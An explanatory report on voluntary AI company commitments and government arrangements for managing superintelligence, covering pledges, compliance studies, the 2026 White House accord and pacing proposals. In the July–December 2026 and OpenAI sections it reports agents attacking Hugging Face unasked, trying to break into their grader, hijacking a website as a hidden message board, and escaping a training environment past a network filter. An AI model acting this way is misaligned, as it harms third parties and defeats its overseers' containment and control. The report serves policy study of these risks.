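# Voluntary commitments between AI companies and lasting governmental arrangements for managing superintelligence

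## Superintelligence, its developers and the two kinds of arrangement

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It remains hypothetical, but by late 2026 the companies closest to building it were publicly asking for limits on it. One way to manage it is through voluntary commitments, which are public promises by companies that no court or authority can enforce. The other is through binding rules, which governments make in national law or by treaty and which also apply to companies and states that never promised anything. A binding rule may still lapse with the next election or technical advance. Much of the debate is therefore about durability, meaning whether an arrangement keeps working as its members, their leaders, the technology and the gains from breaking it change.

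The word "superintelligence" has become ambiguous in the United States. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Federal documents now apply the term to products already on sale. In the technology industry it still usually means future systems that would surpass human intelligence, and a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence uses roughly that meaning.

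A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds AI at or near the highest current level of capability. American frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes Grok. The group changes as trailing laboratories catch up.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work that produces more capable AI. It comes in degrees, and is "full" only when no human takes part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. Amodei has a large stake in the industry, and much of the evidence is inside the companies. How far the process could go is uncertain. According to *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*,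 a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, better software accounted for perhaps half of AI progress over the preceding five years, and AI that could do all AI research might speed up software progress by a factor of ten. The talk also lists factors that could slow this progress, none of which looked decisive to the speaker: good ideas may become harder to find, each new model needs training from scratch, and experiments use expensive computing time.

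Developers may race even if all of them would prefer to go slower. Suppose that two companies are three months apart and that both want six more weeks for safety tests. If only the leader takes the six weeks, it loses half its lead and the public gains little, because the rival releases a comparable system anyway. Neither company can easily see how carefully the other is testing, so each has reason to fear that the other is doing too little. In remarks carried by The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. He also believes that competition for recruits can encourage responsible practices. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those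 companies then take more interest in it.

### July to December 2026

OpenAI traced an attack of 11–13 July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to a swarm of its own agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. The agents were being tested on hacking. In Amodei's account, they acted as a collective and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the grader, the system scoring them. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

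Other incidents followed or came to light. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) relays a Reuters report of 4 September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. OpenAI officials had known for weeks without telling the public. The delay matters as much as the hack to anyone who would rely on company promises, because outsiders could not judge an event they had not heard of.

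On 12 September Amodei published his call for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The same month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that laboratories alone cannot address the risks, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

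The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Technology executives signed it at the White House and promised to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, described it as a set of voluntary industry commitments. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64 per cent thought that AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten considered human control over it an important government priority (cited in IBTimes UK, *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, 2026). These answers are not evidence of which rules the respondents would accept. In November the Democrats won sweeping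 victories in the midterm elections, which made safety legislation more likely.

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Amodei published his second essay, outlining federal legislation and announcing that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) contrast these appeals with the lack of new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since 12 September.

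Three days later the administration's task force met the accord's signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed on deadlines for auditors and internal controls, the last of which is 31 January 2027. The White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) uses some firm language, but it says only that the companies "will aim to" meet the deadline for the board committees that are to review compliance.

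### Four levels of arrangement

The most modest arrangement is a company's own pledge. A unilateral pledge applies whatever rivals do. Anthropic made one in September when it promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. A conditional pledge applies only if rivals or governments take a specified action. For example, a company might promise to pause if its two largest competitors pause. The condition protects the company against falling behind, but nothing happens if everyone waits for someone else.

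In a company agreement, competing developers make commitments to one another that no public authority enforces. They can agree to inspect one another, and those who comply can withdraw if another developer cheats. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products can raise concerns under competition law. The White House accord doesn't fit neatly into this category, because the president hosted the signing and officials now settle deadlines with the companies, but no court can enforce the signatories' commitments.

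National law applies to every developer within a country's jurisdiction, whether or not it consented, and legislators can attach inspections and penalties. An international agreement extends duties across borders but relies mostly on the states that joined to enforce them. International arrangements would include Burnham's pact and much looser forms of cooperation, such as the hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which carries information but imposes no limits.

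These levels differ in three separate ways, so they don't form a single scale from weak to strong. An arrangement can be voluntary or binding, depending on whether anyone can compel compliance; private or public, depending on who makes and runs it; and short-lived or durable, depending on whether it survives change. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 was public and obliged developers to report on their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

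A treaty that a state may leave on notice is a harder case. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range land-based missiles. The treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice. The United States, which accused Russia of secretly breaking the treaty, gave notice in February 2019 and had left by August. The agreement was binding and public, and it lasted three decades despite the exit clause because both sides preferred it to the alternative for most of that time. So a right to leave does not make an arrangement short-lived. The length of the notice period relative to the speed of the technology matters more. Six months gave other governments time to respond to a missile programme. If AI developers are only a few months apart, a state that gave notice and prepared during the notice period could take the lead soon after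 it ended.

Insurers can enforce a private standard. Since the eighteenth century, marine insurers have relied on classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships and grade their condition. An owner whose ship has no grade struggles to find insurance, and without insurance it is hard to trade. The standard was therefore effective without a statute to compel owners, and the system has outlived many governments, some of which later wrote the societies' rules into law. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover an AI developer that had not passed an outside audit. This standard would be private and formally voluntary, but ignoring it would be expensive, and it might last. It would have little effect on a state laboratory or a company rich enough to bear its own losses, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that Amodei fears.

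### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

Since the labels settle so little, it is more useful to ask what an arrangement does:

1. Who is bound? It may be one company, the signatories, everyone in a country, or states as well.
2. What is restrained? A rule can apply to the training of a model, its use inside the company, its release, or the level of capability itself.
3. Who checks? The developer may report on itself, or evaluators, rivals, regulators or foreign inspectors may look for themselves.
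4. What follows a breach? The answer may be bad publicity, the loss of a contract, a fine, prison, or retaliation by other states.
5. How long does it last, and who can change or end it?
6. How are newcomers covered, including companies that do not yet exist?

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November leaves several of these questions open. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Without those answers, nobody can tell how much the proposal would restrain laboratories, though an opening proposal need not answer everything.

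The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is far more definite. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to oversee the industry, and penalties that include breaking up companies and imprisoning executives for decades. The ban would be permanent and would apply to new firms as well as existing ones such as OpenAI. The bill's weak point is its definition of the AI it covers, which is AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or that could threaten humanity. A regulator would have to decide when gains across many separate skills meet that definition. An American statute also would not, by itself, stop a laboratory abroad.

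### The main positions

Sanders and Casar hold that the law should forbid any technology people cannot control, and they would suspend advanced development until federal rules are in place. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, make an argument that helps their case. According to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, the researchers argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose, so approving models one by one could officially endorse reckless work. This is a serious argument against licensing, but it is also a problem for a ban, which requires someone to measure how close a system is to the forbidden level, unless legislators set the limit by something easier to count, such as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

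Amodei rejects a ban, and even a pause, as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first and that its benefits are large. He also believes that developers can make it safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His case for pacing depends on how the extra time is used. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but that today's models are worth studying closely before anyone builds stronger ones. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, replied that nothing in Amodei's plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration of progress. Supporters of pacing and supporters of a ban thus disagree about values and about the factual question of whether safety research can catch up while the technology is still advancing.

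Others would rely on competition and liability. They expect customers to punish unreliable products and courts to make developers pay for the harm they cause, so they see no need for the state to approve models in advance. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, made the argument about competition when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small firms cannot. This objection is stronger against rules that treat every model alike than against rules for only the largest developers, who Amodei says should bear most of the burden. But exempting small developers would also exempt small models that anyone can download and alter. Liability applies only after harm occurs, and only up to what the company can pay.

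Others are wary of any strong central authority, public or private. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* presents a future in which power is widely spread as the safer one, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, contrasted power held by a few companies that control superintelligence with power held by people in a decentralised way. The worry is reasonable, because an authority able to stop every developer could favour some of them or keep the technology for itself. Sanders has a similar fear, that a handful of companies already has too much power, but concludes that the state must step in. Being wary of central authority does not rule out pacing, since OpenAI now asks for shared limits as well. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company had already called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, with people around the world deciding democratically on their bounds,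 though it admitted that it did not yet know how to design such a mechanism.

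## Voluntary commitments and how far companies have kept them

AI companies have made public promises about advanced AI since at least 2018, and their record of keeping them is uneven. They have mostly kept promises that also suited their business, such as describing what a new model can do. They have given much less evidence of keeping promises that cost money or give outsiders access. Anthropic withdrew the most demanding promise, to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, without announcing a pause under it. OpenAI halted valuable work several times in 2026, sometimes without having promised to.

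### What the companies promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, is the standard example of a unilateral pledge. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell short of what those models required. It allowed itself some leeway in an extreme emergency, but otherwise the promise applied whether or not anyone else made a similar one.

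OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known conditional pledge. OpenAI feared a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It therefore pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

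Few companies have ever promised, as OpenAI does in its charter, to give up a race in favour of a competitor. But the wording lets OpenAI alone decide whether a rival shares its values, whether the rival is ahead and how likely it is to succeed. The details are left to agreements that the two sides would negotiate case by case. The clause also has no effect while OpenAI believes it is in the lead, and in the next section of the charter the company says it must stay on the cutting edge.

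The clause's present status is unclear, so a rival would be unwise to plan around it. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026) compared them with the charter in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and found no mention of stepping aside. Altman wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This forecast commits the company to very little. But the charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

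A company can also include a condition that lets it relax its own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability in fields such as hacking and biology, and the safeguards for each. In April 2025 the company added a clause that applies if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements in that case, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

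Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause, which lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others. In its defence, a rule that takes no account of rivals may not survive commercial pressure, and a company that relaxes its rules in public is easier to hold to account than one that quietly ignores them. Much depends on who decides whether the conditions have been met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject internal safety recommendations and a board committee oversees their decisions, but outsiders have no vote.

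When a company makes a pledge to a government, officials can remind it of what it promised. Fifteen companies made such pledges to the White House in 2023, and Apple followed in 2024. The wording is often vague. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company with such a team could claim to have done. The Biden administration said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it set no penalties and assigned nobody to check whether they kept their pledges.

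Agreements between developers are rarer, and so far they have been more about sharing information than limiting development. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities, but they did not promise to slow development.

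### The White House commitments of 2023

The sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments made eight promises. They would test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also label AI-generated audio and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same ground. Because they were voluntary, they remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but this meant little because nobody monitored whether the companies kept them.

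Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024, excluding press reports and leaks. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed in 75.6 per cent of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

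The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 for the other ten companies. Membership may encourage good practice, and the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But the commitments also match its members' main AI business more closely than that of the other companies.

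Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's controls. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, scored only two out of three. The study's abstract gives the average as 17 per cent and its results section as 22.9, but only the lower figure fits the company scores described. The next lowest average was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4 per cent. That result is harder to excuse, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to publicize it.

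Some of the high scores mean less than they seem to. Labelling of AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92.2 per cent, partly because companies that made no such media passed automatically. The eight companies that did make it averaged 83.9 per cent. Every company got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, since all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the institute examine their models.

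Published evidence is an imperfect guide to what companies do. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Companies have a good reason not to describe fully how they protect model weights, because the description would help a thief. The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did other things that worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

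The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but companies selling a product do that anyway. Isolating a promise's effect would require knowing what the company would have done without it, and the White House did not ask companies for that information. In 2024, MIT Technology Review put the question directly to the first seven signatories, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on testing and labelling but less on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders. The two methods point to similar gaps, though both depend on what companies choose to disclose.

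The scope of the promises also changed. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than any on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders had promised nothing about its current products. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Promises are hard to break when their scope can change like this, and it is also hard to establish that a company has kept them.

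### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Companies went further in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. The signatories included France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and South Korea's Naver as well as the large American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to state which risks the company considered intolerable, how it would measure them and what safeguards it would apply. Most importantly, each company committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

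Twenty companies had promised to stop if necessary, but each could set its own thresholds, and a company that set them vaguely enough would never have to act.

By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published one, although this was the easiest part of the promise to fulfil and to check. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new research.

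One of the most common omissions was a capability threshold at which the company would pause development. Without one, it is unclear when the Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model applies. These grades assess only the written frameworks, and a company may behave more or less carefully than its framework requires.

Some of these practices are no longer purely voluntary. OpenAI now publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Companies can still change their voluntary commitments at any time.

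### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had specified its own stopping point more carefully than most companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. For each level, the policy described the abilities that would move a model up and the safeguards Anthropic needed to have in place. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to stop training stronger models until they were. Anthropic argued that this gave its staff a commercial reason to solve safety problems, since solving them would let the company move on to the next model.

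The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections of the next safety level. Anthropic did not pause because the protections were ready in time. The episode shows that Anthropic was willing to add safeguards, but not whether it would have paused if they had not been ready.

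Anthropic had also qualified the promise by then. An October 2024 revision allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. Anthropic instead promised to publish roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models. Semafor reported at the time that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge to pause, once unilateral, now depends on having such a lead, which is rare while the leading companies are so close together.

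Competition was Anthropic's main reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping, and that binding itself alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to study the most advanced models. It also found that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped when it wrote the original policy.

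Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He thought the company was moving to triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk had not kept up with the technology. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm. The newsletter Transformer titled its account of the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

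The timing is the hardest part for Anthropic to explain, because it already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to stop whatever rivals do matters only if there are rivals. If competition justified dropping the promise in 2026, it is not obvious when the promise could ever have applied. Anthropic can answer that it expected other companies or governments to adopt similar rules, and that the promise lost much of its purpose when they did not. That is a reasonable explanation for changing its mind, but it also means that anyone who had treated the 2023 text as a substitute for law was relying on a prediction about how others would behave.

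Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, even though it had withdrawn its commitment to pause nine months earlier.

### What made OpenAI stop in 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the strongest evidence that a frontier developer will make real sacrifices for safety, but most of them followed an incident, so they are weaker evidence that earlier promises work.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused frontier workloads that could run code or reach the internet. It then introduced stricter isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI clearly made these changes because the existing barriers had not contained the agents.

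The decision about Astra on 7 August was based more on an existing rule. After preliminary tests of Astra, then an unreleased model, OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

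The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI was in one respect more cautious than this rule, because it acted on a suspicion before it had classified the model. But it let compliant work on Astra continue, and it had left the safeguards largely undefined. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already complained that the company had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI was now working out that response when it already had the model.

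On 18 August, OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and said that its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But it acknowledged that the incident had shown its safety assumptions were too weak, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president for research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

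OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and Astra began to reach selected customers on 3 September. The two-week pause was a third as long as the six-week delay that Amodei called "very substantial". OpenAI could not have known in advance how quickly the repairs would go, so the pause was not trivial, but the company never had to give up a product or let a rival move clearly ahead.

OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff in the same weeks. At the end of July it disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Senior people in other teams took over areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI described the cuts as streamlining before its stock-market flotation. Specialists may well have more influence inside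 the teams that build models, but a company can dissolve the group that knew most about applying a commitment without changing the text that outsiders see.

The September pause also followed an incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then suspended other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported.

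OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, and The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, presents the decision as part of the company's policy of holding models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding a model that tests poorly is how a good safety policy should work. The policy predated the decision, but much of the policy was a response to an accident. OpenAI had tightened its standards since July, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training.

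It is hard to say how much the Preparedness Framework contributed. Even without it, OpenAI would probably have paused something after its agents broke into another company. But the framework provided a set of tests and a recognised level of danger, which made it easier to stop work on Astra before that model had harmed anyone. The evidence also comes almost entirely from OpenAI, so outsiders cannot confirm how much work stopped or how costly the interruption was.

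Another reason to be cautious about generalising from these pauses is that OpenAI's interests largely matched the public's. An agent that escapes from OpenAI's systems threatens the company as well as everyone else, and a company preparing for a flotation has good reason to avoid another embarrassment. A harder test would be a model that was profitable, well behaved in public and dangerous mainly to outsiders, when a rival was about to release something similar.

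### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026, "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page long. Trump signed it alongside Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI president Brockman, and Musk, whose AI company xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments. The new accord covers fewer companies than those commitments did and includes no foreign developer.

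Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

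The monitoring applies during training as well as after release. A rule covering only released products would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which involved agents OpenAI was testing internally. Having several layers also makes it harder for one executive to hide a problem.

But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that worked as designed could pass. The four layers do not set a level of capability at which a company must stop, or require the auditor's findings to be published. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

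The accord creates no legal duty, though a court might one day treat a broken promise as evidence of negligence. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. AP also gathered the views of several academics. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers would reduce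 the risks.

In their study of the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and allow the public to verify compliance. The accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did, since most of these companies build frontier models and the duties concern that work. Companies must now admit an auditor, which improves internal verification, but the public still depends on what they choose to release.

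The commitments are still weakest on precision, even after the meeting on 3 December that set the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor, according to the White House statement carried by CNA. It is also to announce by then a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment in "critical areas". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, also the target date for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls they are to audit. No one had fully defined the "critical areas" when the companies agreed to the dates, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor.

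## What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both called for shared restraint in late 2026 but proposed different limits. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to slow the process by which one AI model helps build the next. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how capable a model may become before safeguards catch up. That summer, some employees of both companies had called for preparations to slow down.

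### From the July letter to Amodei's three steps

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026. Constantin counts 1,134 signatories from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the letter as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. Much of the later discussion was about whether to prepare for a slowdown at all and when one would be prudent. Preparing for one involves governments, because only they can change competition law for participating companies or bind companies that refuse to take part.

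News of the Hugging Face attack then alarmed many people following the discussion. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and that the company noticed only after the attack. A developer that can miss this in its own systems would have trouble assuring others that it is going slowly.

Amodei's plan of 12 September has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. He would start by embedding evaluators at every frontier developer to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment, during training as well as in the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check a company's conduct "at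 the level of nuts and bolts". He regards such checks as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei also wants legislation, but he expects it to take time and thinks companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. Altman was less worried than Amodei about the legal obstacles to coordinating. Within days he said companies could begin without legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

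Altman also said that older policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, had focused on the release of finished models. Before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable, OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the run is safe enough to begin. A company can do this immediately and without anyone else's agreement, but it is still judging its own work unless outsiders can read and challenge the safety case.

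Amodei's last step is for the United States and other democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Meanwhile, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He hopes these measures will preserve a large enough lead for democracies to slow down safely, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate.

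Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. The September plan did not specify how the companies would gain that time, but his November essay offers a more definite mechanism.

### Five principles for legislation

In November, Amodei published what he called an early outline of legislation for companies at or near the frontier, along with steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News detailed the five principles. The table pairs each principle with Anthropic's closest existing practice.

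| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before general release, and also when a developer starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally; publication of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports, parts of which METR reviews |
| Testing and auditing | Tests and audits by a government body or a third party that the government has approved | Lets METR and other outside groups test its models |
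| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's | Has hosted six METR staff since October |
| Limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve the next generation | Is trying out a 14-day wait |
| Pacing by capability | Safety and security standards that rise with a model's capabilities | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

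The two columns differ most in who can stop a model. Under the proposed law, officials could block a model's training, internal use, or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk or failed to meet the standard for its level of capability. The evaluators Anthropic has invited in can investigate and publish their findings, but Anthropic decides what to do about them.

The proposal also covers models before they go on sale, including those a developer uses only internally to write code for its next model.

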